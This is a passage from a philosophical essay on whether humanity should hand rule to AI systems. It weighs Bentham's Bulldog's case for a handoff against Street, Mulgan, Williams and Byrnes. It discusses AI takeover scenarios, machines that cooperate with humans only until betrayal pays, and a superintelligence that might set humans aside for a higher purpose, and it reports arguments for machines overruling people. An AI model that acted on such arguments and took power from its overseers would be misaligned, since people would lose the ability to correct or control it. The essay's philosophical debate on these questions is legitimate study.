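The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If a handoff today had a 2% chance of success and fifty years of testing would raise that to 80%, handing over now would be better than never doing so, but it would still be a terrible mistake compared with waiting. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when.

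### Disenfranchisement and alien values

People might object that a handoff takes the vote away from humanity, or makes it worthless. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future beings will probably be digital, so human rule would exclude the majority. He argues that in a world with very many digital minds, the only way to prevent a handoff is to disenfranchise them. He also doubts that taking part in decisions has much value apart from the quality of the decisions. We elect representatives, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks voters should choose which cancer treatments to develop. And he thinks that if machine rule benefited billions of beings for every human who lost influence, the loss would be worth it.

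The claim about digital minds has a gap, because humans could also prevent a handoff by creating fewer of those minds or none, and beings who never exist aren't disenfranchised. The comparison with children is awkward too, because children grow up. The essay's rejoinder that a machine parliament is fairer than a human one also depends on who makes the members. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful people could produce millions of digital minds that would all vote in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he supports a handoff only to virtuous AIs, and that AIs under the sway of a company or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could make them virtuous until the handoff and then use its access to rewrite them. That seems right, and it makes an AI's good character less reassuring when someone else can change it.

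The other worry is that the machines might find moral truths that humans hate. Philosophers distinguish between caring about particular good things, such as forests or one's children, and caring about whatever turns out to be good. Many people care mainly about the particular things. An environmentalist who was told that the ideal universe contains no forests might stop caring about the ideal universe.

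Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans keep unfettered control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while machines use the rest of the cosmos for whatever matters most. He thinks both sides would get nearly everything they want, because common-sense morality mostly concerns what happens near Earth and distant galaxies take a very long time to reach. He adds that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway unless somebody fixes them in place, and few people would want to live by values the ancient Egyptians had fixed for them.

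This offer is attractive, but it concedes a lot. If humans may rule the solar system even where the machines know better, then either something besides the quality of decisions counts in favour of human rule, or the offer is only a way to win human consent. He considers it a sacrifice worth making for good values elsewhere, which suggests the second. In that case, the machines would have a moral reason to withdraw the offer once they no longer needed human consent, and humans would control the solar system only for as long as the machines allowed it.

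His most philosophical reply is that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. If your drink is poisoned, you have a reason not to drink it, whatever you want at the moment. In the same way, if your better-informed self would care about the moral truth, you should care about it now. Another newsletter reader had asked an AI system for a critique, which identified the weak point. Learning about the poison doesn't change your goal, since you wanted to stay alive all along, but moral reflection might. A realist will say that some goals really are better than others, and that it would be odd to believe this and not care. That is a fair answer, but it means a realist must give up the preference for human rule if the moral facts go against it.

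### Whether machines would find moral facts and follow them

According to Forethought's summary of an interview with him, Bentham's Bulldog leans towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge. Anthropic hedges in a similar way in its guidance for Claude, which the essay quotes. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the true ethics if there is one that binds all rational agents. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into, or, if there is no such consensus, ideals such as honesty and care.

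We can tell a machine to follow the true ethics, but nobody knows how to check whether it has succeeded. Engineers can test a bridge and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but philosophers still disagree about totalism, so there are no agreed answers to test a machine's moral philosophy against. The essay suggests surveying philosophers about whether AIs argue better than the best humans. In the interview, he and Fin Moorhouse also discussed training AIs with different rules for forming beliefs and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that they were right, but weaker evidence than it seems if they all learned from the same human writing. Moorhouse doubted that letting AIs evaluate themselves works well enough.

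Suppose a well-tested AI concludes that the suffering of wild animals outweighs nearly everything else, and that humanity should remake or remove most of nature. No philosopher can fault its argument, though many feel that something must have gone wrong. If its developers retrain it until it gives a more comfortable answer, they haven't handed over the decision, and they may have trained out a moral discovery. If they follow its recommendation, they are trusting a judgement they can't check on a question where a mistake would be irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog would want much more testing first, but humans can only mark tests whose answers they already know, and he wants to hand over decisions because there are moral questions whose answers humans don't know.

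A machine that found the moral facts would also have to act on them. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral reasoning as the ability to step back from one's own motives and ask whether to act on them. A machine with this ability would not be bound to its original goal, but the article adds that it would not be guaranteed to get morality right. *Against Coercion* expects genuine moral agents to adopt any objective values that exist, but argues that they would not do so under forced control, because an autonomous agent won't willingly keep norms that its makers use to suppress it. That conclusion seems too strong, because misusing a true norm doesn't make it false, and an agent that cared about moral truth would know this. Coercion might instead make such an agent distrust what its makers say is true.

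The essay mostly avoids assuming that smart AIs will converge on good values. It requires evidence of alignment before the handoff, and Forethought's summary of the interview lists why smart AIs won't necessarily arrive at good values as one of the topics. If moral realism is true, there are correct values for a machine to have, but developers still have to align the machine with them.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

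A defender of human rule might accept all this but say that people can find at least one moral fact without a machine, because nearly everybody can see that human life matters most. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives realists a reason to worry about beliefs like this one. Street, the constructivist whose view came up earlier, thinks realists can't explain how people could know that such beliefs are true, though she isn't trying to show that they are false.

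Street's first premise is that natural selection has hugely, though indirectly, influenced what humans value. Our ancestors inherited basic tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding their young. Reflective judgements, such as the belief that we ought to help those who help us, developed from these tendencies and weren't themselves inherited. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's children, and the mothers would soon stop holding it against them. Street says that the details of her evolutionary story are speculative and that her conclusion depends on its outlines being correct.

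Realists then have to say how this influence relates to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, people who follow their evolved values are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. They would get there only by luck. Thousands of years of reflection don't solve the problem, because people reflect by judging some of their values by others. If this influence has distorted all their values, the ones they use to correct the others are distorted too.

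Alternatively, a realist can say that evolution favoured people who could see moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. Its rival is that certain judgements helped our ancestors because of what they made people do. On this view, the judgement that you should look after your children works a little like the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove. It links a situation to a useful response, and would do so whether or not it was true.

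Street thinks the rival explanation is much better. It is simpler because it needs no moral truths. It is also clearer. Seeing a fire helps a creature avoid being burned, but independent moral truths can't physically harm anyone, so it is hard to see how detecting them would have helped. The rival also explains more. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Evolution can explain that tendency, but many of us now think it is a moral mistake, so the realist can't explain it as a perception of the truth.

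One of Street's examples is the belief that killing humans is much more serious than killing plants or other animals. Ancestors who held this belief survived and reproduced more successfully than those who didn't, and intelligent lions would presumably have come to believe the same about lions. Evolution would have made people confident that human life matters most whether or not it does, so a realist can't use that confidence as evidence that it does.

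The example of outsiders makes the belief that humans should rule harder for a realist to defend. To keep it, the realist must class it with concern for one's children, which survives reflection, and not with contempt for the neighbouring tribe, which doesn't. Successionists class it with the contempt. Evolution explains both attitudes, so it can't settle which classification is right.

Street's argument counts equally against the handoff. She points out that her dilemma applies to any cause that shapes values without regard to their truth, not just evolution. An AI's training is such a cause. If the AI learns from human writing, it begins with values that evolution shaped, and developers then adjust those values to suit customers and company policy. It may reflect faster and more consistently than any human, but like a human it has to judge some of its values by others. Bentham's Bulldog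 guesses that a successful handoff would reach the optimal world if realism is true. If Street is right, realism would instead give him a reason to fear that even a brilliant and sincere machine would confidently pursue the wrong values.

### A realist reply, and what it costs

Realists can answer Street's dilemma in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard course, sets out another common response: if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which seems crazy. Street says in a note that she thinks the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, though she leaves the subject aside.

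Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. If a given basic moral claim is true, he argues, realists can accept that evolution didn't track the moral truth. If the claim is false, they can accept that evolution did track it.

Suppose, for example, that it really is good for creatures to live and flourish. Evolution would have made our ancestors value their lives and their children's lives because that helped them reproduce, and so would have given them a roughly true belief without anyone having perceived a moral fact. The match between belief and truth wouldn't be a coincidence, because on this supposition the thing evolution made them value is worth valuing. Street would say that the supposition itself comes from evolved values, so the realist is using those values to check themselves.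 That is true, but we also check memories against other memories and eyesight against other observations, and few people stop trusting either. The reply works if the realist may assume at least one moral truth.

Pain is the most popular candidate for that truth. Street argues that even the badness of pain depends partly on the attitude of the creature feeling it. Some patients report that after taking a drug they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and it is hard to insist that the sensation is still bad for them. A realist can accept this and still say that it is bad for a creature to have an experience it can't bear, and that this would be so even if everyone, including the creature, believed otherwise.

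These replies defend moral facts that aren't specific to humans. If flourishing is good and suffering is bad, this holds for any being that can flourish or suffer, including a dog and perhaps a machine. The replies give a reason to think that human life matters, but not that it matters *most*. To defend the second claim in the same way, the realist would have to assume it at the start. It would also be a strange coincidence if ours were the one species whose evolved partiality matched the moral truth.

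Street's own position is more favourable to the preference for humans. She thinks nothing was valuable until there were living creatures that valued things. On her view, if people's belief that human life comes first survives scrutiny in light of their other judgements, it is true for them, and its evolutionary origin doesn't count against it. The realist can't defend the preference this way, because he set out to find a standard that binds humans and machines alike.

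### A cosmic purpose without humans

The philosopher Tim Mulgan removes the last reason for assuming that such a standard would favour human beings. In *Purpose in the universe* (2015) he defends what he calls ananthropocentric purposivism, the view that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. He borrows arguments for a purpose from theists and arguments against a benevolent God from atheists, and claims that the combined case is at least as strong as the case for theism or atheism. Human suffering, for example, is hard to reconcile with a loving God but is roughly what one would expect if whatever made the universe had no interest in us. A philosopher recommending the book on Five Books describes humans, on this view, as an accidental by-product on the way to some greater intelligence.

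That sounds like Sutton's stages of the universe with a purpose added. But such a purpose wouldn't make it acceptable for people to treat each other as by-products. Forrest notes in his *Review of 'Purpose in the Universe'* that Mulgan combines it with a utilitarian ethics that gives great weight to suffering.

Mulgan applies the idea to AI in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press). He says that most writers on the subject follow Hume and assume that a mind could know everything and still want anything. Followers of Kant think that knowledge should change what a rational being wants, so that rational beings will end up wanting the same things. Mulgan argues that nobody can ignore the possibility that Kant was right, though he doesn't claim that Kant was. His reason is that a superintelligence that reliably looked after us would have to understand from the inside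 what it is like to have goals that somebody can thwart and relationships that can go badly. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

A mind like that would want to understand the universe, since knowledge helps with any goal. It might discover a God, or a reason why the universe exists, and give up its old aims for the sake of what it found. Optimists assume this would be good for humans, an assumption Mulgan calls anthropocentric. The machine might find a God to whom we don't matter, and set us aside with regret. Trying to build a friendly machine could then leave us worse off than building an unreflective one.

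One can dispute the Kantian half of this argument. A reader commented below the article that for Kant morality is a formal principle and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end, so there is no reason to expect rational beings to share a cosmic goal. A Kantian still needs Christine Korsgaard's argument from Kant to succeed. If it does, rational beings would share respect for each other, and a machine that set aside humans for a higher purpose would be violating the standard it had discovered.

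If Mulgan's view is coherent, it is a problem for the grounding argument even if it is false. On his view there is a transcendent source of value, so step 3 is false and the sceptic's argument fails, but that source gives human lives nothing that would make human rule preferable. A believer can answer that God has revealed his love for humans, as Pope Leo and Wolterstorff think, but that answer rests on the revelation rather than on the existence of a source, and a secular realist can't appeal to revelation.

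Such a realist can still claim decent treatment from any ruler, human or machine. If killing people for their atoms is wrong whatever anyone wants, a machine that did it would be acting wrongly, not just acting on different tastes. Realism can also support caution, because if there are moral facts and nobody can yet tell whether a machine has found them, people have good reason to keep the power to overrule it. That reason would weaken as tests of machines' moral judgment improved, and someone who would still refuse to hand over to a machine that had passed every test must be relying on some other reason.

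## Bernard Williams's alien rulers and loyalty to humanity

One such reason is loyalty. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defends it in *The Human Prejudice*, which downes.ca's *Bernard Williams* lists as a lecture at Princeton in 2002. Williams thought people could put humans first without making a mistake, because humans matter to them, though he did not think God or the universe gives humans their importance. If he was right, step 1 of the grounding argument is false, since people can have good reason to prefer human rule even if human lives have no worth beyond what humans value.

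### No cosmic test

Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated human beings, while Luther thought they were deeply fallen. Williams points out that both views give humans a definite importance in the scheme of things, since Luther's God still watches people even if he may not admire them. Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily about the tiny earth and the pitiless expanses of space. Williams suspects that Russell still assumed humans had some measure of cosmic importance, and only changed the amount from a lot to very little. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

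Williams thinks people who feel this kind of gloom confuse failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant from it. Their lives can matter or fail to matter only from their own point of view, unless they someday meet other creatures whose opinion they could respect. So a person who stops believing in God and concludes that human lives don't count is still judging them by a religious standard. Richard Sutton seems to do the same when he ranks stars, planets, life and machines from "the point of view of the universe".

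The argument is less effective against secular moral realists. Williams suspects that anybody who calls one thing "simply better" than another relies on the cosmic point of view. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, reasonably asks why they would have to. Erik Wielenberg's basic moral facts, for example, don't require a universe that cares about suffering, and Williams mostly dismisses such views rather than refuting them. But he doesn't have to refute them to reject step 1, because people can prefer humans without believing in a cosmic ranking, whether or not there are moral facts.

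### A reason without a further reason

Some critics say that putting humans first implies that humans are more important, period. Williams answers that it need only mean that humans are more important *to us*. Other critics say that this doesn't justify the preference. In their view, "she's one of us" is no more a reason than "he's white", so the preference is a prejudice.

Williams replies that some racists discriminated without defending it, because nobody they listened to asked them to. When racists did have to defend it, they seldom said just "he's black". They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which would at least have been relevant to jobs and votes if true.

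People treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking what those people can do. They also say openly that they believe in human rights. Unlike other animals, humans have complex languages, literature and technology, but Williams can't see how these differences would justify eating other animals and not humans. He also thinks someone can use an insecticide without believing it better for humans to flourish than insects, which he calls "truly wonderful".

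Peter Singer would replace "human being" with "person", and he cites with approval a definition of persons as self-aware beings that exist over time. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If it counts because people value it, then being human should count too, because people also value that. If people say instead that the world is simply better for containing self-aware beings, he thinks they are imagining that the universe approves of the qualities they happen to have.

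Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who is aware of all suffering and cares about it equally. Many utilitarians use this figure to correct human bias. Williams thinks taking on every creature's pain for even a few seconds would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone guided by that experience would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both reply that the observer would also take account of happiness.

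Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes both replies and defends Williams with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would make everyone happy in the end if it meant torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no. A sane observer might likewise find that no amount of joy made up for so much pain. The observer could well feel that way, but Singer only needs the observer to compare outcomes, and people can judge which of two hospitals is better without feeling every patient's pain. Singer and Savulescu are right on this point, but their replies don't answer Williams's question about why self-awareness should count when humanity doesn't.

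### The benevolent managers

Williams observes that the only moral question about other species so far has been how we should treat them, since no other animal can argue with us. So he imagines intelligent visitors from space who can argue with us.

Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights if they want to eat us. The case is also easy if they offer help that we can recognise as help. He is more interested in the cases in between. In one, the aliens' faces seethe with what look like worms, but they are kind and just want to live with us, "rather closely". They might also want, without aggression, to make the world more disgusting.

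In the case most like machine rule, the aliens are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence or self-assertion by a species makes a society unstable. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their other peculiarities.

Williams calls the humans who side with the aliens collaborators and those who oppose them resisters. The resisters organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to an ethnic group, such as the Basques, that defends its identity against another group that wants to absorb it. They appeal to loyalty to their species, which he thinks people already have. This loyalty explains why people rush to the burning building without asking questions. They have never had to spell it out, because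 no other creature could answer by appealing to loyalty to *its* species.

The collaborators have to use arguments that other humans can follow, and presumably they share those arguments with the aliens. Perhaps they appeal to principles that any rational being could accept. Williams notes that such principles might not support the collaborators, because humans and aliens might be too different to live together and might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. But if the two groups are going to live together, the shared principles might give humans no right to keep their peculiarities, in which case the collaborators would be right by their own standard.

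Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know human history well, conclude that people can't be reformed and that this part of the universe won't improve until somebody removes them. The collaborators might agree. If they were reluctant, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer calls it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing humanity. If one did, he thinks the courageous answer would be "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert even when morality requires him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether the collaborators'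 own morality could justify resistance.

Singer's answer is consistent, and Williams has no argument that would prove it wrong to someone who feels no loyalty to the species. But anyone who gives that answer must be ready to help remove humanity if the judge decides against us. Most people are probably not ready for that, and Williams explains why they needn't see their refusal as a failure of reason.

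The milder proposal is a worse test of loyalty because a universal moralist has a good objection to it: nobody, human or alien, should alter others' minds without their permission. A better test would be aliens who left human minds alone and only wanted to govern. They would set taxes, run courts and settle wars better than we do. This is close to the handoff to machines that Bentham's Bulldog recommends. Plenty of people would still refuse, and they might say that they would rather humans ran things. That could be loyalty, or it could be a dislike of anyone governing them without their consent, which would be just as good a reason to refuse a human ruler.

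### Would the same words serve a racist?

Savulescu thinks the differences between racism and the preference for humans are accidental. Racists could stop inventing facts about intelligence and simply say "he's one of us", and humanists could start offering bad rationalisations, such as the claim that humans have souls. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes Buck, a white racist who offers no theory. Buck favours white people because he disrespects black people, and he has never given much thought to anyone's moral status. Jaquet uses the example to argue about how to define speciesism, but it also shows that racism doesn't depend on invented facts.

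Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, not how they must work. He adds that Williams says the difference doesn't rule out that the human preference is a prejudice. Both points are accurate, but they largely concede the objection. A racist who said only "he's one of us" would be no better than one who cited false science, so offering no further reason for the human preference doesn't make it acceptable.

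Williams gives a better answer to the comparison with racism elsewhere in *The Human Prejudice*. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Humans have to act as trustees for pigs because pigs can't argue their own case. This distinguishes racism from preferring humans to pigs, but not from preferring humans to outsiders who can argue, such as Williams's own aliens or a machine that asks why it has no vote. The comparison is therefore more worrying for defenders of human rule than for people who put humans before animals.

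The resisters might still differ from racists in what they are loyal to. Savulescu later explored this possibility with Pugh and Kahane in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016). They imagine that you can save either your drowning brother or two strangers. You may save your brother because of your relationship, but you couldn't justify saving one stranger over two others on the grounds that the one was of your own race. They suggest that partiality is reasonable only when it rests on a valuable attachment. Humans may have such an attachment to each other, because only they shared the part of history in which people developed the abilities that separate them from other animals.

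They test the idea with two fires. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the abilities of a person, and they think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is a person too, and they think you might be allowed to prefer the human. They call the reason for this preference very weak and admit that it could turn out to be speciesism. But unlike Williams's defence, their idea provides a test that loyalty to a race would fail. White people have a shared history too, but much of what makes it a history of *white people* is the exclusion of others. The resisters would have to show that the history of humanity is not like that, and humanity's treatment of other animals makes this harder to show.

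### Whether being human is arbitrary

Savulescu also argues that being human just means being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes, and that neither has any moral importance. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks this shows only that the *scientific* idea of a species doesn't matter. We wouldn't mind because we would still count our silicon neighbours as human, using an idea of humanity much older than genetics. He credits this point to Diamond and the philosopher Raimond Gaita, among others. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why views like Williams's seem so misguided to people who favour enhancing humans.

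A case that Jaquet takes from the philosopher Travis Timmerman supports Grau. Two human parents have a baby, Anomaly, whose DNA has mutated so much that she doesn't belong to their species on any genetic definition. She looks like any other baby, but her mental abilities will never exceed an average dog's. Timmerman expects that people who put humans first would change their minds when they heard about her. Jaquet, who thinks speciesism is real and widespread, predicts that most of them would instead insist that Anomaly is human and reject the genetic definition.

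That seems right, so the charge that species is arbitrary doesn't address what people mean by "human being". But if silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, a machine isn't excluded just because it is made of silicon.

Savulescu also argues that people don't really value humanity, even in their own sense of the word. They would feel much less urgency about the burning building if they heard that everyone inside was permanently unconscious, and doctors disconnect such patients' feeding tubes. He infers that people care about persons. Grau answers that disconnecting a tube doesn't clearly show that nobody values the patient's life, and that other practices also count as evidence, such as Diamond's example of not eating the dead.

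In an experiment reported in *Speciesism in AI* (2025), people and language models chose between saving a human and saving a chimpanzee. The cognitive capacities of both varied. People consistently chose the human, whatever the capacities. The models showed no preference when the capacities were equal, and they often chose the more capable individual, even if that was the chimpanzee. So Savulescu seems to be wrong about what most people value, at least when the human has some mental life left. The models also differed from people on the point Williams defends, which might worry someone considering making a machine the judge. Yet in another part of the study, the models were more willing than people to save one human over many dogs or pigs, so they did not simply give humans less weight.

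### The dispute about reasons

Williams believed that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from what already motivates you. Philosophers call this internalism about reasons. Savulescu thinks the defence of loyalty depends on it and that it has absurd results. For example, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. He thinks some reasons don't depend on what anyone wants, such as the reason that the badness of somebody's pain gives people to relieve it.

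Grau replies that Savulescu oversimplifies Williams's view. According to Williams, people are motivated by their loyalties, emotional habits and projects as well as their present desires, and deliberation and imagination can change all of these. So indifferent parents may well have a reason to care, if they could come to see it. Grau adds that even if Savulescu is right that some reasons are independent of motivation, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. But nobody has shown that it is, so Savulescu's objection still has some force.

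But a sceptic who uses the weaker version of the grounding argument can't make this objection, because if its step 3 is true, no independent moral fact can count against loyalty to humanity. A sceptic who says that loyalty needs a deeper justification, and that nothing has one, faults loyalty for not meeting a standard he thinks doesn't exist. Williams accused Russell of the same confusion. Only a realist, such as Singer in his answer to the aliens, can consistently say that loyalty to humans gets the moral facts wrong.

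Diamond has also defended Williams's essay. She thinks some of its critics, including Singer and McMahan, misunderstood it, and she connects it with Williams's wider criticism of moral theory. That connection explains why he seems unbothered by the demand for a principle. Williams doubted that a commitment is respectable only if a theory justifies it, and he would have doubted this about friendship as much as about loyalty to humanity. His critics can fairly answer that loyalties have done a great deal of harm and need some check. Williams agrees about the harm, and mentions the lies and violence that often go with group identity, but he thinks people have to check their loyalties using the values they already have.

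In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya makes the bolder claim that we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that animals lack. He argues that this is equally true of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. If he is right, a secular philosopher can account for the standing that Wolterstorff thought only God's love could give the most impaired humans. But even if humans have a special standing compared with animals, that doesn't settle how they compare with a machine that can reason and reply.

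### If the rulers were machines

Nobody built Williams's aliens or invited them, but people who build machines that might rule humanity are responsible for those machines. If a machine can suffer, its makers can't treat it as an invader. They can decide not to build it, which wrongs nobody, but getting rid of it once it exists and has interests might wrong it. So it is easier to stay loyal to humanity without wronging anyone before the machines are built.

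The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers them a further reason. He defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate one form of it with a family that keeps a barely serviceable old table because a dead relative built it. Cohen thought we have a similar reason to preserve human beings, which is "that they are us". This is directly relevant to successionism, because it doesn't require humans to be better than their successors. Cohen admitted that enough new value could outweigh the bias, and Pugh and colleagues suspect that it may be only a habit of preferring what already exists.

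Williams assumes that the aliens in his story are benevolent, but a machine's benevolence depends on its makers. The question "Which side are you on?" could therefore also divide humans in a way he didn't consider, with the machines' owners on one side and everyone else on the other.

Machines would also share more with us than the aliens do. A machine that learned from human writing would know human history better than any alien visitor could, and its idea of kindness would come from us. That probably isn't enough for the kind of partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe, which depends on having taken part in a history rather than having read about it.

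Yet machines could take part in history from now on. A machine might serve as a village's doctor for forty years, deliver most of the people who live there, and sit up with their dying parents. If the villagers then said that it was one of them, they would mean that it belonged to their community, not that it was biologically human. In a lecture, the philosopher Peter Railton (2022) speculated that humans and AI systems might develop something like "communities of trust", and this village could be one.

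Williams leaves room for such a thing, perhaps without meaning to. He says the "we" who ask whether humans matter are people who discuss the question with others and hope they will listen and reply, and he adds that these are human beings. When he wrote, only humans could join such a discussion. The doctor can listen and reply, but it isn't human, at least in the ordinary sense. Williams could answer that our values express what we are, and that a machine that never had a childhood and needn't grow old would take part in the conversation without sharing all of those values. That may be true of the doctor, but it is also true to some extent of people from very different cultures, who still belong to humanity.

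But belonging to the village doesn't mean the doctor should run it. Membership might give it a vote, or at least a right to speak at meetings, but the other villagers have these too, and none of them gets to rule because of superior judgement. A collaborator who says that machines should govern because they have become part of "us" has only given a reason to include them.

### What loyalty permits

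Williams doesn't think loyalty to humans excuses cruelty to other beings. In *The Human Prejudice*, he points out that "humane" describes kindness to animals as well as people, and he grants that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies. Grau finds the moral arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares extend their concern to minds that run on transistors.

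A family can refuse to let a wiser and richer couple bring up its children without proving that it is the better family, but it may not poison the couple's well. Refusing machine rule is like refusing the couple, because in most cases we never owed the machine the power to govern us. So even the weak partiality that Pugh and colleagues allow might justify a refusal, although they think it counts only after we have met our stricter duties to persons who aren't human. If the machine is a person, torturing it or letting it suffer because it isn't one of us would violate those duties.

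The comparison works less well when human rule affects others. If the aliens would close the factory farms, the pigs have a large stake in who wins, but nobody can ask them which side they are on. If humans kept millions of suffering digital minds, a machine that wanted to free them would have a serious complaint, and "they aren't us" would not answer it. Loyalty can give humans good reason to keep governing themselves, but human domination also covers machines and the future, and humans would need some other reason to govern everyone else.

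## Defending human values without moral facts

The slogan of Williams's resisters, "Defend humanity", wouldn't move an alien. In 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist mocked people in a similar position, who fear AI but don't believe in moral facts. He compared them to a soldier who admits he would wave a different flag if he came from another country, but then goes to war and kills for the flag he has. The soldier knows that the men he shoots could say the same about theirs. He can't ask them to see the value of what he is fighting for, because he thinks there is no value to see. "It is the most important thing, and there is no reason for it," he thinks. By the end he wishes he were allowed to give it up.

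In *Response to nostalgebraist* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sometimes calls himself a "doomer", quotes this passage at length and accepts most of it. He agrees that he would value suffering if he had been born a sadistic sociopath. But he wasn't, so he opposes it and invites others to join him. He finds the ending "wildly confused" because he sees no reason why he would wish to give up the things he cares about most.

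The soldier wants to be rid of the flag because he finds it pointless, so he must be judging it by something else he values. People who care about their friends don't usually have another value that makes those friendships seem pointless. They know they would have made different friends if they had grown up elsewhere, and this doesn't make them want to be rid of the ones they have.

Byrnes also concedes more than he needs to. Suppose a man stops his car to help an injured cyclist. Evolution and his upbringing may explain why her injury moves him, but his reason for stopping is that she is bleeding. Like the parents who made their daughter give back the toy, he has a reason to act, even if it wouldn't be a reason for every possible mind. The comparison with a flag is misleading because a flag matters only as long as people treat it as important, while the cyclist would still be hurt if every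 driver stopped caring about cyclists.

When the anti-realist says that this would be bad, he relies on values he has now, as everyone must. He can't use those values to persuade a driver who feels nothing when he sees her.

### What to say to someone who doesn't care

In support of anti-realism, Byrnes tells a story he thinks he read in a popular book. As he remembers it, people tried to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it is the right thing to do, and the sociopaths mostly learned how other people think and became better at manipulating them. The story doesn't support anti-realism because, as a commenter on Byrnes's post points out, a realist can accept that a psychopath might agree that what he is doing is wrong and still not care.

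The story does show that moral realism wouldn't help the soldier much. If there were moral facts and his side had them right, he could think the enemy was mistaken, but that wouldn't stop them from shooting.

The realist does have an advantage in justifying force. Another commenter asks why anyone should go to jail if they haven't *really* done anything wrong. An anti-realist can answer that prisons protect people, and that nearly everyone wants protection, including most prisoners. But he can't say that a prisoner deserves prison by a standard that binds the prisoner whatever he cares about. People who are already suspicious of the idea of deserving punishment won't miss this claim, but many others will.

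Enemies who share no values can also make deals. Nostalgebraist can't imagine a world of brilliant machines, each with its own silly goal, that never notice how much they lose by cheating one another. Byrnes agrees that they would notice, but he thinks they could cooperate without caring about each other at all. Companies do this every day with contracts, collateral and audited accounts. Machines might even jointly design a successor that they would all willingly give their resources to. So their cooperation wouldn't show that they were kind. Byrnes expects machines to be kind only if something in their design or training makes them so. Otherwise, he thinks, they will work with humans while that serves their goals and betray them when it no longer does.

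If he is right, an anti-realist has an ordinary practical reason to fear such machines, and doesn't need to prove to them that they are wrong. But this is a reason to keep power only from unkind machines, and Byrnes would not necessarily mind kind ones having it. He argues that a distant future of AIs that don't value anything like friendship or compassion for its own sake would be bad. He thinks his ancestors back to the Pleistocene would agree, so he denies that he is imposing his tastes on posterity as Lewis's Conditioners do. He and nostalgebraist agree that a future without humans could conceivably be good if it were full of life, love and beauty.

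Byrnes separately objects to AI that kills everyone because people don't want to be murdered and their children have plans, such as working for Nintendo. This objection doesn't depend on a theory of the distant future, but it also doesn't apply to a machine that takes power and leaves people alive. One commenter thinks that outcome is more likely in an AI takeover, partly because the AI might be at least slightly kind, though he still sees a substantial chance of a billion deaths.

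### Whether anything would matter

Bentham's Bulldog, the moral realist who would hand most big decisions to machines, argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it isn't bad if everyone dies. He grants that anti-realists may condemn the same acts he does, but objects that on their view nothing *really* matters.

The usual answer is that "matters" means "matters to someone". Suppose a woman is in a waiting room while surgeons operate on her son, and a philosopher sitting next to her convinces her that there are no moral facts. She still stays, because her reasons for wanting her son to live never depended on moral facts.

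The realist can reply with a harder case. Suppose a man has no family, nobody knows he exists, and he is so depressed that he no longer cares whether he lives. The realist would say that his death is surely still bad, even though it matters to nobody. An anti-realist can answer that it matters to the people now thinking about him, since most people care about strangers they will never meet. The same answer applies to the painless death of all humanity. Nobody would be left to mind it, but people mind it now, just as they care about what happens after their own deaths when they write wills or plant trees that will outlive them.

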